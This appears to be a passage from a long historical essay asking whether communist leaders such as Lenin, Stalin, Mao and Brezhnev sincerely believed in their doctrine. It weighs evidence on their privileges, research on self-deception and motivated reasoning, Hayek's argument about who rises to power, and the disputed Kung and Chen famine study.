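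Gateway to Russia's *7 popular legends about Stalin* nevertheless calls Stalin's asceticism a myth. He had about 20 official residences and never carried money because he didn't need any. He set his own salary at 10,000 roubles a month and also earned large royalties.

Stalin's flat and dacha cost 26.3 million roubles in 1951, according to Oleg Khlevniuk's biography, quoted in Your Freedom and Ours' *A few points that might interest people* (2015). This was about 220 times his yearly salary and 3,300 times the average yearly wage. The figure includes guards and servants, so it reflects his fear of assassination as well as his taste for comfort. A year later, official surveys found that the average Soviet citizen could afford an egg every six days.

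Stalin therefore owned little but lived like a very rich man. Comforts that come with a post, unlike private wealth, cannot be sold or left to children. Stalin gave Marshal Georgy Zhukov a dacha for life after the battle of Moscow, but Zhukov's daughter remembered inventory numbers on everything down to the dishes, according to Gateway to Russia. New residents of the House of Government, the apartment block for senior officials, signed for 54 kinds of fittings, including the doorstops, the London Review of Books reports. If a resident was arrested, the family had to leave. *Red House* (Holleran, 2017), a review of Slezkine's book, notes that those who came back from the camps did not get their flats back, even after Khrushchev had denounced Stalin.

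These arrangements tied officials to their posts much more tightly than money would have. A rich minister who quarrels with his president can resign and live on his savings, but a Soviet minister who quarrelled with his superiors could lose his home, his doctor and his source of decent food in the same week. He therefore had a strong reason to please whoever could dismiss him and to keep professing the official doctrine, which makes his professions weaker evidence of what he believed.

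Trotsky argued in *The Revolution Betrayed* (1936) that privileges lose half their value if a man cannot pass them on to his children, and that Soviet officials would therefore eventually want to own the factories they ran. Many officials did become owners in the 1990s.

Leonid Brezhnev came closer to private wealth with his collection of foreign cars. Richard Nixon gave him a Cadillac in 1972 and a Lincoln in 1973, and Brezhnev promptly drove the Lincoln around Camp David at alarming speed with Nixon beside him. In a Soviet joke, Brezhnev's mother admires his houses and cars, then asks what he will do if the Bolsheviks come back. The cars show that he liked luxury, but they don't show that he had stopped expecting communism. His family's gains depended on his protection. Six years after he died, a Soviet court sent his son-in-law Yuri Churbanov, a former deputy interior minister, to prison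 for bribery.

### Five grades of food at Yan'an

Yan'an, the Chinese communists' wartime capital in the north-west, had a reputation for equality. In the spring of 1942 the party newspaper there published *Wild Lily*, an essay by Wang Shiwei, a translator who had been a party member since the 1920s. Wang (1942) wrote that the party divided clothing into three grades and food into five. Sick comrades could not get noodle soup, and young students got only two meals of thin rice porridge a day. When someone asked the students whether they had eaten enough, party members had to lead a chorus of "Yes, we're full!" Meanwhile, healthy "big shots" got more than they needed.

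Wang was a credible witness because his own grade entitled him to officials' clothes and a better kitchen. He also reported that some of his opponents denied there were ranks at all. Others said that people with more responsibility should consume more, that a new salary scale would soon bring differences anyway, and that the Soviet Union had ranks too. He answered that while everyone was struggling, those with the most responsibility should share the hardship.

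His demands were modest. He wrote that communism was not the same as egalitarianism, and he accepted extra food for the sick and somewhat better treatment for officials from outside the party. *Introduction to ‘The Yenan Literary Opposition’*, which Gregor Benton wrote for the 1975 English translation, points out that Lenin had taken the same position after the revolution. The Soviet Politburo abandoned it in 1932, when it let Communist specialists earn as much as everyone else.

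Mao himself had attacked bureaucratic habits that February, and Wang probably thought he was helping. Instead, the party put him through a mass show trial. Many people in Yan'an took his side at first, and *A haohan in Yan’an* (Barr, 2024) finds that the novelist Xiao Jun defended him most vigorously. But other critics, including the novelist Ding Ling, gave in and denounced him. The party sent Wang to work in a matchbox factory, and security men shot him in 1947 as the communists were evacuating Yan'an. According to Red Guard publications cited by Benton, Mao later said that security men had shot Wang and that the Central Committee had disapproved.

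### Mao's patches and Mao's villas

A museum in Mao's home village of Shaoshan displays a pair of his pyjamas with 73 patches. His staff recalled that he gave up meat for about seven months during the famine, starting in late 1960. The pyjamas are probably genuine, but the curators chose them to show his frugality and would have done so whatever he believed. Giving up meat is somewhat better evidence, since few people outside his household could have known about it then. It suggests he felt some shame or sympathy once he grasped the scale of the famine. But giving up meat did nothing for the villages, and he could have fed far more people by stopping grain exports.

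Officials also built or reserved villas for Mao all over the country. They built one at Dishui Cave, near Shaoshan, between 1960 and 1962, while people in the province were starving. Mao had reportedly asked for a few thatched huts. He spent eleven days at the villa in 1966.

Much of what people believe about Mao's daily life comes from *The Private Life of Chairman Mao* (1994), the memoir of his doctor, Li Zhisui. Li describes a special farm that supplied the leaders, laboratories that tested their food, and Mao's affairs with young women. He had burned his diaries in 1966 and wrote the book from memory in the United States. Mao's former secretary Lin Ke, his head nurse Wu Xujun and another of his doctors published a rebuttal, saying that Li claimed to have witnessed events from before he began treating Mao regularly. Their loyalty to Mao gave them a reason to defend him, but two of them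 had worked beside him for years. The historian Frederick Teiwes doubted that Li knew much about high politics.

Li is most reliable about what he would have seen as Mao's doctor, such as Mao's meals and sleeping habits, and least reliable about Mao's motives. Tourists can visit Mao's villas, so the case that he lived in great comfort does not depend on Li's account.

### What plain living can prove

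Plain living is what economists call a costly signal, meaning behavior that reveals something about a person because some kinds of people would find it harder to keep up than others. A greedy man would suffer if he had to wear patched clothes for decades, so a leader who does it willingly is probably not greedy. But plain living doesn't distinguish a believer from a man who wants only power, because neither gives up anything he values.

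Under the likelihood test, plain living can be evidence that a leader was not greedy while barely helping to distinguish a believer from a power-seeker. Suppose a historian thinks a leader equally likely to be a believer, a power-seeker or greedy, and guesses that 70 in 100 believers, 60 in 100 power-seekers and 5 in 100 greedy men would live plainly. When she learns that he lived plainly, the probability that he was greedy falls from a third to about 4 per cent, while the probability that he was a believer rises to 52 per cent and that he was a power-seeker to 44 per cent. António Salazar, the dictator of Portugal from 1932 to 1968, was also famous for his frugality, though he never promised a classless society.

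Lenin's reprimand over his pay rise is good evidence against greed, especially since the letter wasn't published until 1933. It also suggests that he took his rule about officials' pay seriously. A cynical ruler who didn't care about money might have accepted the rise, since refusing it gained him little. Stalin's greatcoat and Mao's pyjamas are weaker evidence, because both men could have almost anything they wanted without paying for it.

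It is just as easy to infer too much from privilege. A leader with a villa plainly did not believe that everyone should live alike now, but the doctrine promised equality only later. A sincere believer could accept a villa if he thought it helped him work. However, Marx's rule for the first phase of communism tied rewards to work, and 20 residences are hard to justify on that basis.

### Whether leaders hid it

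The most useful question is whether leaders concealed their privileges and punished people who described them. Someone who honestly thinks the revolution requires unequal rewards has a respectable argument and can make it openly, as Lenin did over experts' pay in 1918 and Stalin did over skilled workers' wages in 1931.

Leaders kept other benefits quiet. Medvedev writes that during the war and the years after it, high officials began to receive a monthly envelope of untaxed cash, often worth more than their salary, and did not tell junior staff in the same institution. In the 1970s the American journalist Hedrick Smith found one of Moscow's best closed food shops behind a door marked "Bureau of Passes".

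Leaders may have hidden these things only because they feared public anger, and the fear was justified. Boris Yeltsin made officials' privileges one of his main targets, and in March 1989 he won about 89 per cent of the vote in Moscow. A sincere Communist might have thought that ordinary people were not ready to understand. That is a much weaker reason for hiding the envelopes from junior officials, most of whom were party members who had studied the same doctrine. If their superiors thought the money was fair payment for heavier duties, they could have put it in the salary scale.

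Wang's case is slightly different, since everyone at Yan'an could see who ate what. The leaders could have answered him with the arguments he had listed himself. According to Benton, the prosecution largely did not dispute his description of the ranks and instead attacked his past links with Trotskyists, at a time when the party used "Trotskyist" to mean a Japanese spy. The leaders had some reason to fear bad publicity in wartime, and Time's *CHINA* later quoted the essay from a copy smuggled out of the communist area. That fear would explain stopping the newspaper from printing more essays like it, but trying the author as a traitor suggests that the leaders doubted their defence of the ranks would persuade even fellow Communists.

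The envelopes and Wang's trial are therefore strong evidence that leaders doubted that their privileges were justified, or at least that they could justify them to their own side. They are much weaker evidence about whether leaders believed in future equality, because an official could be ashamed of his closed shop and still hope that his grandchildren would live in a society that did not need one.

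## Self-deception and the choice between sincere and cynical

"Sincere" and "cynical" can describe a leader's view of one claim at one moment, such as whether his collective farms will feed the country, although he may also be unsure. The terms describe a whole career poorly, because the same man can believe in a classless future and lie about last month's arrests. They also leave out how he came by his beliefs. Stalin's confidence in collective farms in 1929 would count as sincere even if he had reached it by avoiding every report that they were failing.

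Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people seek and weigh evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want. If this leads someone to hold a convenient belief against the evidence he has, he is deceiving himself, and his belief is sincere but not an honest mistake.

### How a person can fool himself

When one person deceives another, the deceiver knows a truth that the victim doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two puzzles that arise if the deceiver and the victim are the same person. A leader deceiving himself about a failed harvest, for example, would have to believe both that it had failed and that it had not. He would also have to be deceived by a trick that he knew he was playing.

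Some philosophers answer that the mind is divided. Donald Davidson thought a boundary between conflicting beliefs was enough, while others imagine a separate part of the mind that deceives the rest. A person can also deceive her later self. Suppose an official destroys the records of her crime and writes false diary entries, expecting to forget what she did. A year later she reads the diary and honestly concludes that she is innocent. This avoids both puzzles, but most self-deception happens faster and with much less planning.

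Alfred Mele argues that self-deception requires no such plan. In his account, someone deceives himself if his wishes bias how he treats the evidence and so lead him to a false belief, when the evidence he has better supports the opposite belief. A mother who badly wants her daughter to have no learning difficulties may explain away each bad school report without ever deciding to mislead herself or secretly knowing the truth.

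Mele's account is more useful to historians, because they can check how a dead leader treated welcome and unwelcome reports, but not whether one part of his mind hid beliefs from another. In 1929 Stalin boasted of the growth of collective farms on the lower Volga, while a commission dismissed the inspectors who had criticised them. The account also distinguishes self-deception from being deceived by others, as Mao mostly was until the autumn of 1958.

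Critics ask why people don't then believe everything they would like to be true. Mele replies that people guard against the errors that would hurt them most. If he is right, rulers should be realistic about threats to their own power and careless in judging harm to other people. A peasant who wrongly trusted the collective farm might starve, but Stalin would not. Mele's account fits Lenin's retreat in 1921, when he feared that his government would collapse, and Stalin's pause in collectivization in March 1930. It does not fit June 1941, when Stalin dismissed repeated warnings of a German invasion that nearly destroyed him.

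### Believing in order to persuade

In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people evolved to deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. They argued that someone who believes his own story shows no signs of lying, spends less mental effort keeping the story straight and may face milder punishment if others find him out.

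The economists Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested the idea on 288 people in Munich. They competed in groups of four on an intelligence test. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers that they had come in the top two of their group. Everyone privately estimated their chance of having come in the top two, and could win money for accuracy. Those who expected to persuade interviewers put it at 62.0 per cent on average, and the others at 57.8 per cent. Both groups were overconfident, since half of the participants had come in the top two.

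That difference was barely significant, and would not have been without one very pessimistic participant. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8 per cent against 54.4.

Schwardmann and van der Weele also tested whether confidence made candidates more persuasive. Before the interviews, they gave each candidate a hint about his result that was wrong a quarter of the time, so some people became more confident by chance. Each candidate then said one sentence to each interviewer. An extra percentage point of confidence raised the interviewers' estimate of the candidate's chances by about a third of a point. In a related experiment, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people who looked for information about their own performance did so in ways likely to bring good news.

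These experiments show that the prospect of persuading others can inflate private beliefs, but they don't show that self-deception evolved for this purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes several objections to that idea. People are poor at detecting lies, so a liar has little need to believe his own lies. Someone who didn't care about the truth could persuade just as well, and would still know the facts when he needed them. Self-deceivers also often fail to deceive anyone else.

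The theory fits some communists better than others. Before 1917 Lenin had no police and little money, so he had to win people over by argument. By 1937 Stalin could force people to agree, so he had less need to be convincing. However, a leader may keep a belief that helped him rise even after he no longer needs it.

Revolutionaries also spent years arguing one side. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied the effects of doing so by surveying 473 competitive debaters, whom tournament organisers had randomly assigned to defend or oppose a motion. After 15 minutes' preparation, the debaters already thought that facts favouring their side were more likely to be true, and that their side had the stronger case. Hearing the other side for an hour did not remove the effect. Raising the prize for accuracy tenfold made no detectable difference to their factual beliefs.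 More experienced and successful debaters shifted their factual beliefs less, but were just as overconfident about their side's case.

The shifts were modest, about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies, and the surveys measured them within hours. Nobody knows whether the effect would multiply over thirty years of arguing for one party or soon level off. Lenin chose his side, so he presumably believed in it before he began to argue for it.

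### Judging one's own case

People are biased about what is fair as well as about their own abilities. In a study by David Messick and Keith Sentis, participants heard that someone had received $25 for seven hours of work, and said what ten hours of work should earn. They thought $30.29 was fair if someone else had worked the ten hours, but $35.24 if they had done so themselves.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues studied the same bias using a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Pairs of people read the same 27 pages of evidence and played the plaintiff, who was asking for $100,000, and the defendant. They had half an hour to settle and paid legal fees for every five minutes of delay. If they failed, a judge who had read the same file set the award. In a 1995 experiment, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle when they knew their roles before reading, but only 6 per cent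 when they learned them afterwards. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment with largely similar results. The gap suggests that the bias arises while people are reading, which is why Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, blame selective evaluation of the evidence.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, then tried to remove the bias in 49 pairs of business students. In the control condition, plaintiffs expected the judge to award $21,783 more than defendants expected, and 35 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When both sides first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap fell to $4,676 and only 4 per cent failed to settle. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had not helped. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they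 themselves were immune.

Communist leaders often judged disputes in which they had a stake. When a leader decided how much grain the state could fairly take, or whether his own party should keep power, nobody on the other side could make him reconsider the evidence. He could have asked for a list of the weaknesses in his position, and Peng's letter to Mao came close to being one.

Philosophers disagree about how much self-deception excuses. Elizabeth Linehan argues that the more harm people could do by acting on their beliefs, the more carefully they should examine them. By that standard, a ruler who decides what millions will eat has a very heavy duty to examine his. Neil Levy doubts that self-deceivers are usually to blame, because they don't know when their judgment is biased. The lawsuit experiments partly support him, since even warning participants about the bias didn't help. But a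 ruler can know that frightened subordinates won't correct his bias, even if he doesn't notice it himself.

### How denial spreads down a hierarchy

The economist Roland Bénabou explained in 2013 how whole organisations can come to ignore bad news without anyone ordering them to. In his model, people suffer in advance from losses they expect, so they have a reason to look away. But someone who looks away will also make worse decisions. Put simply, he will avoid the truth if

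s × (U + H) > C

Here *U* is the loss that other people's actions will cause him whatever he does, and *H* is the good outcome he can imagine if he looks away. *C* is the harm he will do himself by acting on a false belief, and *s* is how strongly he now feels about the future.

Suppose an official works on a disastrous plan, with *s* at 0.5, *H* at 10 and *C* at 12. If his colleagues are realistic, they will soon drop the plan, and his unavoidable loss is only 4. Denial is then worth 7 to him, less than the 12 he would lose by it, so he accepts the truth. If his colleagues persist with the plan, his unavoidable loss rises to 30 and denial is worth 20, so he denies the truth too. Bénabou calls this "mutually assured delusion". Denial spreads this way only if other people's denial makes things worse for him, because if he gained from it, the truth would be easier to bear.

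A leader's mistakes hurt his subordinates far more than theirs hurt him, so both denial and realism tend to spread from leaders to subordinates. Yulia Piatnitskaia was in the position the model describes. She trusted the head of the secret police even after his men had arrested her husband and son. She could do nothing to get them back, so facing the truth would only have caused her pain.

Fear would produce much of the same behaviour as denial. A county secretary who reported an imaginary harvest in 1959 might have believed in it, or might have known that honesty would ruin him. If he knew the harvest was imaginary, we would expect him to have quietly stored food for his own family, which he would have seen no need to do if he believed his report. Bénabou's model shows how sincere denial could have spread through the Chinese party, but historians seldom have evidence detailed enough to establish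 how much of it there was.

### Masks and what lies behind them

Czesław Miłosz, a Polish poet who had served communist Poland as a diplomat before he defected in 1951, described how educated people lived with a doctrine they doubted. In *The Captive Mind* (1953) he borrowed the word *ketman* from a nineteenth-century French account of Persia, where religious dissenters supposedly hid their views from the clergy and took pride in fooling them. He found many varieties of *ketman* in Eastern Europe. One man praised Russia while despising it. Another thought Stalin had betrayed the revolution, but served him because he believed only Stalin's victory could save it.

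Ketman starts as concealment, which is closer to cynicism than to self-deception. But Miłosz thought that after playing a part for years, a man could no longer tell it from himself. The debating experiments make this plausible, since people in them moved towards a position that someone else had chosen for them. It did not happen to everyone. Anatoly Chernyaev wrote Brezhnev's speeches and still recorded in his diary that the country was at a dead end.

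Miłosz knew the people he described, but he had served the same government and needed to explain why. Gustaw Herling-Grudziński, a Polish writer who had survived a Soviet camp, thought ketman was an elaborate name for fear and opportunism. Miłosz also wrote mainly about intellectuals who had to obey, and rulers have less need to hide their opinions.

In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), the ruling party practises doublethink, which means holding two contradictory beliefs at once and accepting both. Philosophers have puzzled over how anyone could do this, and Orwell made it a skill that the party teaches. Party members alter a record, forget that they have done so, and can remember it again when they need to. The novel is fiction, not evidence of what real leaders believed, though Orwell had seen communists spread lies about their left-wing allies in the Spanish Civil War.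 One of the novel's rulers says in private that the party seeks power purely for its own sake, but no comparable statement by Lenin or Stalin has come to light.

Lars Lih distinguishes between external ideology, what leaders told the public, and internal ideology, what they told each other. He finds the same story in both, in which the workers have a mission to take power and build socialism, and need inspired leaders to accept that mission and carry it out. If he is right, the leaders were not consciously lying about the story. But comparing the two ideologies can only expose conscious lies, because a leader who has deceived himself will tell his colleagues what he tells the public. Biggart answers Lih with Marx's remark that one cannot judge a person by what he believes himself to be. The story gave its tellers the leading role, so they had a motive to accept it without much scrutiny.

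### Four beliefs across the cases

The table applies the four kinds of belief to the leaders. Many of the entries are judgements of probability.

| | The goal | The means | The right to rule | The reported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenin | Probably believed in it | Changed his mind in 1921 | Never doubted his party's | Admitted failures, but saw plots on thin evidence |
| Stalin | Probably believed in it, but set no date | Trusted collective farms despite the damage | No sign of doubt | Knew of the famine but misread its cause |
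| Mao | Thought it close in 1958, distant by 1961 | Lost confidence in the Leap | Treated criticism as a threat to it | Deceived at first, later punished those who could inform him |
| Brezhnev's circle | Mixed, with much private doubt | Kept them largely from habit | Defended it | Franker in private than in public |
| Gorbachev | Believed in a changed version | Kept revising them | Gave up the party's monopoly in 1990 | Misjudged what held the system together |

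Most of these leaders seem to have believed in the goal of equality, which was easy because it lay in the future and present failures could not disprove it. Their confidence in their policies wavered more, since failed policies caused hunger and revolts that even a biased observer had to notice. Their belief in their own right to rule hardly changed, although it benefited them the most.

Marxism as the Bolsheviks understood it made that belief easy to defend. Stephen Kotkin told Patel that the doctrine appealed to intellectuals partly because it put them in charge and let them attribute ordinary people's disagreement to "false consciousness", a failure to understand their own interests. By this reasoning, an election defeat showed that the voters needed leadership. The Bolsheviks also stopped holding elections they could lose, so they seldom faced such evidence again.

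Self-deception would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove it. People who doubted their right to rule, such as the Menshevik leaders of 1917, tended not to become dictators, so the men at the top may have been certain from the start. And not every leader did what was convenient. Gorbachev had as much to gain from the party's monopoly as Brezhnev had, yet he gave it up, slowly and under pressure.

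### What would count against self-deception

Self-deception is worthless as an explanation if it fits every possible document, and it can easily be used that way. If a leader's letters sound devout, a historian can say he had convinced himself, and if they sound doubtful, that he was suppressing the truth. Historians therefore have to say in advance what evidence would rule self-deception out. The clearest example would be a private record in which a leader acknowledges the truth and plans to lie about it.

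Soviet leaders sometimes acknowledged in private what their government hid from the public. In March 1959 the head of the KGB, Alexander Shelepin, wrote to Khrushchev about the Polish prisoners whom the Soviet police had shot in 1940 at Katyn and elsewhere. He gave the number as 21,857 and proposed destroying their files, because an accident might expose the operation and contradict the official story that the Germans were responsible. Neither man can have deceived himself about who killed the Poles. Lenin made a similar private acknowledgment in his letter of March 1922 about the clergy, as did Stalin in his letter of June 1932 about famine in Ukraine. Stalin's questions for the prisoners of 1930 are more ambiguous, because he scripted their confessions and yet seems to have believed in the plot.

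All these records concern facts or motives for particular acts. Comparable evidence about the goal itself would be a letter in which a leader said a classless society would never come and discussed how to keep people hoping for one. The closest evidence is the remark that Brezhnev's niece attributed to him, which nobody can check. The absence of such a letter from Stalin's papers is only weak evidence that he believed in the goal, since a careful cynic would not have written one.

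Self-deception would also be the wrong explanation for a leader who had made an honest mistake. Such a leader would have asked for bad news, protected those who brought it and changed his mind about as fast as the evidence justified. Mao did some of this in the spring of 1959, but stopped when he turned on Peng that July.

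## Whether sincerity changed the outcomes

Most of these leaders probably believed in future equality, but their belief may have made no difference to the people they ruled. On one view, ruthless people will eventually end up in charge of any state that concentrates power, whatever its founders hoped. If that is right, historians could explain the deaths under these leaders without asking what the leaders believed.

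### Who rises, and what power does to them

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic version of this argument in "Why the Worst Get on Top", a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He rejected the consoling idea that totalitarian regimes were cruel only because "blackguards and thugs" happened to found them.

Hayek thought that anyone who tries to plan a whole economy soon has to take dictatorial powers or abandon the plan, because people disagree about what to produce and for whom. The dictator then needs subordinates who will deceive the public, inform on colleagues and run camps. Decent people refuse these jobs or do them badly, so a willingness to do bad things helps people get promoted. And since the leader alone decides what the state is for, he has no use for officials with moral convictions of their own. In another extract, the Mises Institute's *Why the Worst Get on Top*,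 Hayek grants that an English or American fascism might find a better type of leader if it came about without violence, but he did not expect it to be much more tolerable in the end.

The chapter opens with Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely, but most of it describes how selection determines who reaches the top, not how power changes people once they are there. Preventing these two problems requires different remedies. A party could weaken selection by changing whom it promotes, but stopping a decent leader from going bad in office would take rivals who could remove him.

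Promotion can fill the top of a ruling party with ruthless people even if nobody intends it. Suppose that one in ten people who join will destroy a comrade to get ahead, and that each round of promotion doubles the ratio of these people to everyone else. The ratio starts at 1 to 9 and reaches 32 to 9 after five rounds, so they make up about 78 per cent of the people at the top, even though nobody's character has changed. But the result depends heavily on how much the party rewards ruthlessness. If each round raised the ratio by only a fifth, the ruthless would make up about 22 per cent of the top after five rounds.

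A system that promotes ruthless people can still be led by believers. If half the ruthless entrants and half the scrupulous ones believe in communism, half the leaders will too. Believers may even find it easier to destroy a comrade, because they can tell themselves that the cause requires it. Selection would then raise the share of believers. Hayek expected such a system to prefer officials without convictions, but Robert Eikhe, who had asked Moscow for executions in 1937, still professed his faith in the party's policy days before the police shot him.

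### Evidence from the two parties

Peng Zhen, who later ran Beijing, had the kind of career Hayek would have predicted. China Books Review (2026) describes how he won Mao's affection as a "brutal enforcer" in the Yan'an campaign of 1942 and publicly criticised senior figures, including Zhou Enlai, at Mao's request. He joined the Politburo in 1945, ten years before Deng Xiaoping. But in 1962 he suggested that Mao shared the blame for the famine, and in 1966 he became one of the first senior victims of the Cultural Revolution. By then he had helped destroy a legal system that might have protected him. One career is weak evidence that brutal people were more likely to rise, because nobody has counted the brutal enforcers who were never promoted.

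In the Soviet party, the men who competed to succeed Lenin had to help destroy one another's careers. Zinoviev and Kamenev helped Stalin defeat Trotsky, and Bukharin then helped him defeat Zinoviev and Kamenev, as Patel recounts in *On Kotkin's 2 volumes on Stalin*. At that stage, defeat still meant expulsion or exile.

Khrushchev told the party congress of 1956 that the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidates (70 per cent) elected to the Central Committee in 1934, most of them in 1937 and 1938. He was trying to blame Stalin, but he had sat on that committee himself, and his audience knew many of the names.

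It is harder to say what kind of person this killing selected for, but it seems to have spared mainly those who were useful to Stalin, with a good deal of luck involved. Ruthlessness did not guarantee safety, since the dead included Eikhe and two heads of the NKVD, Yagoda and Yezhov, who had all been ruthless. Stephen Kotkin pointed out to Patel that Stalin was having policemen killed while they were still carrying out the murders. The Terror did not favour gentle people either, as Molotov and Kaganovich survived after approving many executions.

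Kotkin puts more weight on corruption by power. He told Patel that Stalin was not yet the Stalin of the Terror when he gained power, and that ruling made him so. Between 1923 and 1928 Stalin offered to resign six times, and each time his colleagues begged him to stay. Within about ten years he had killed nearly all of them. They had worked with him for years and would hardly have kept him if they had foreseen this.

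Stalin's colleagues knew he was ruthless with other people. He had officers shot on suspicion at Tsaritsyn, on the Volga, in 1918, and Lenin's testament had warned them about him. Selection can therefore explain how a man willing to shoot strangers reached the top, but corruption better explains why he later had his friends shot. Kotkin attributes this change largely to collectivisation. Stalin's colleagues also wanted to end private farming but thought it impossible, and they criticised him as he carried it out. By the end, he held a grudge against them and had a much larger secret police.

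### Rank and grain in China

In the most ambitious attempt to measure the effect of career incentives during the Great Leap famine, Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces whose leaders were full members of the Chinese Central Committee with provinces whose leaders were alternates, the rank below. Alternates had a lot to gain from promotion, because full members had much more power and privilege. Full members had almost no chance of rising further, because the Politburo had only about 20 seats, and most belonged to founders of the party and veterans of the Long March or guerrilla war (Farley 2011, *Displays of Loyalty*). If ambition drove the seizure of grain, alternates should have taken more than full members.

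Kung and Chen found that during the Great Leap Forward, provinces led by alternate members of the Central Committee had an excess procurement ratio about 3 per cent higher than those led by full members. This corresponded to about 1.11 additional deaths per thousand people, or roughly 33,000 deaths a year in a province of 30 million. They calculated that rank alone explained 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate, and concluded that grain seizures varied with career incentives, not with leaders' ideology or personal quirks.

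Even if this result is correct, other causes account for five-sixths of the excess deaths. The death rates of Anhui and Shaanxi in 1960 differed by 56 per thousand, about fifty times the effect of rank. The result is also weak evidence about sincerity, since an official can believe in the Leap and want a promotion.

There is now good reason to doubt the result. In an *Expression of Concern* (2023), the editors of the American Political Science Review warned that Kung and Chen's article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. They mentioned misreported model specifications and indicators that had been compiled or calculated incorrectly. Nobody can rerun the analysis on the original data, which Kung and Chen say are unavailable. The journal did not require authors to deposit data when it published the article.

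The editors referred readers to two articles from 2014. One, by Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao, repeats Kung and Chen's main phrase in its title, with a question mark. The other, *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014), compared leaders who ranked just above the cut-off for full membership with those just below it, since people so close in rank should have been alike in most other ways. The gap in grain procurement near the cut-off was three times the average gap between the two groups. This design is better in principle, but China had fewer than 30 provinces, so very few of their leaders can have been near the cut-off.

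Differences in poverty also complicate any comparison of provinces. Ó Gráda reports that measures of the harvest and of regional income alone explain about half of the variation in excess deaths, though he warns that this result relies on official harvest figures. If alternates tended to govern poorer provinces, poverty may have caused some of the deaths that Kung and Chen attributed to ambition.

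A comparison of villages in Anhui by the historian Chen Yixin supports the idea without depending on the disputed data. According to James C. Scott's summary in the London Review of Books, communes tended to limit the damage when their officials were local people with strong ties to the peasants, while outsiders were more likely to strip a commune of grain to please their superiors. The party may have sent outsiders to places already in trouble, so this evidence isn't conclusive either.

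Kung suggests that Mao promoted some radical but lower-ranked leaders shortly before the Leap to show others what he would reward. Li Jingquan, the party chief of Sichuan, joined the Politburo in May 1958, and more people probably died in the famine in his province than in any other. If Kung is right, Mao's convictions mattered even though his subordinates were acting from ambition. His desire to reach communism quickly determined what they competed to do, which was to report large harvests and deliver grain.

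### The same goal under different institutions

The Bolsheviks and the Scandinavian social democrats began with much the same goal. Sweden's Social Democrats took their first programme, in 1897, largely from the Marxist programme of the German party. When they first governed alone, in 1920, they appointed a committee to study how to bring industry into public ownership. They left office that autumn after doing badly in an election. The committee worked into the 1930s, but no government carried out a general nationalisation. As Kotkin told Patel, the Swedish party accepted markets, private property and voting, and expected to move towards socialism gradually.

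Social democrats also had to bargain with farmers. Denmark's social democratic prime minister, Thorvald Stauning, needed farmers' votes, whereas Stalin needed only the peasants' grain. On 30 January 1933, eight days after Stalin had barred hungry peasants from leaving Ukraine, Stauning made a deal with Denmark's main farmers' party. He agreed to devalue the currency, which helped farmers sell butter and bacon abroad, and in return the party let his social reforms through parliament.

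These institutions protected people who had votes and organisations far better than people who had neither. Between 1935 and 1975 the Swedish authorities sterilised about 63,000 people, most of them women and many under pressure. Social Democrats led the government for nearly all of that time. They sincerely thought they were improving public health, and the people they harmed could do little to contradict them.

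Denmark and Sweden differed from Russia in important ways that could also explain the different outcomes. They stayed out of the First World War, had no civil war afterwards, and were richer. Many of their farmers already owned land, while Kotkin thinks the Russian peasants' hunger for land made a radical revolution possible. The socialists also differed in their beliefs about their right to rule. The Swedish party accepted that it could govern only with majority support, and much of its revolutionary wing left in 1917 to form a separate party. We therefore cannot tell how much elections restrained the social democrats and how much they would have restrained themselves anyway. But the social democrats do show that people can hold the goal of a classless society for decades without killing for it.

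### Less belief in the same party

Brezhnev took over a one-party state with censorship, a secret police and collective farms, much as Stalin had left it. His circle seems to have had far less faith than Stalin's in the future that state promised, and his government killed far fewer Soviet citizens. In December 1975 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, reported that the courts had convicted 1,583 people of anti-Soviet agitation or slander since 1967. In 1937 and 1938 alone, by the official count, Soviet authorities had passed roughly 680,000 death sentences.

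Mass killing ended when Stalin died in 1953, and his successor, Khrushchev, was a believer, so a loss of belief does not explain why it stopped. Khrushchev promised communism within twenty years and closed churches to prepare for it, but he did not carry out a terror. Andropov's report gives 3,448 convictions for 1958–1966, a period when Khrushchev was mostly in power. This is about twice the later figure but far below Stalin's.

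The main change in 1953 was in the leaders' power over one another. Khrushchev and his colleagues had Lavrenty Beria, the security chief, shot that year and put the police under the party's control. When Khrushchev defeated Molotov and Kaganovich in 1957, he sent Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador and Kaganovich to run a factory in the Urals. His colleagues voted him out in 1964 and gave him a pension. All of them had lived through the purges of 1937 and had an obvious interest in never repeating them. Disagreeing with the leader was therefore much less dangerous under Brezhnev than under Stalin, even though the formal institutions were similar.

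Brezhnev also had less need to use force. Stalin had already taken the peasants' land, and it took less violence to control people who remembered the Terror. Nuclear weapons made an invasion much less likely, so Brezhnev had less reason to fear a fifth column.

Soviet leaders kept using force abroad after losing faith in a classless society, since a government can fight for an empire without that faith. Brezhnev's Politburo sent the army into Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, and common estimates put the Afghan dead at around a million over the next decade. At home, the loss of belief apparently made leaders less eager for grand campaigns. Khrushchev ploughed up the steppe and pushed maize into regions too cold for it, while Brezhnev mostly left domestic policy unchanged.

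### Two believers with failing policies

Lenin in 1921 and Mao in 1959 each faced the failure of a policy he had believed in. Lenin gave up the grain levy, while Mao attacked his critics at Lushan and revived the Great Leap Forward for another year. There is no sign that Lenin's belief was weaker than Mao's, but Lenin still had colleagues who could contradict him.

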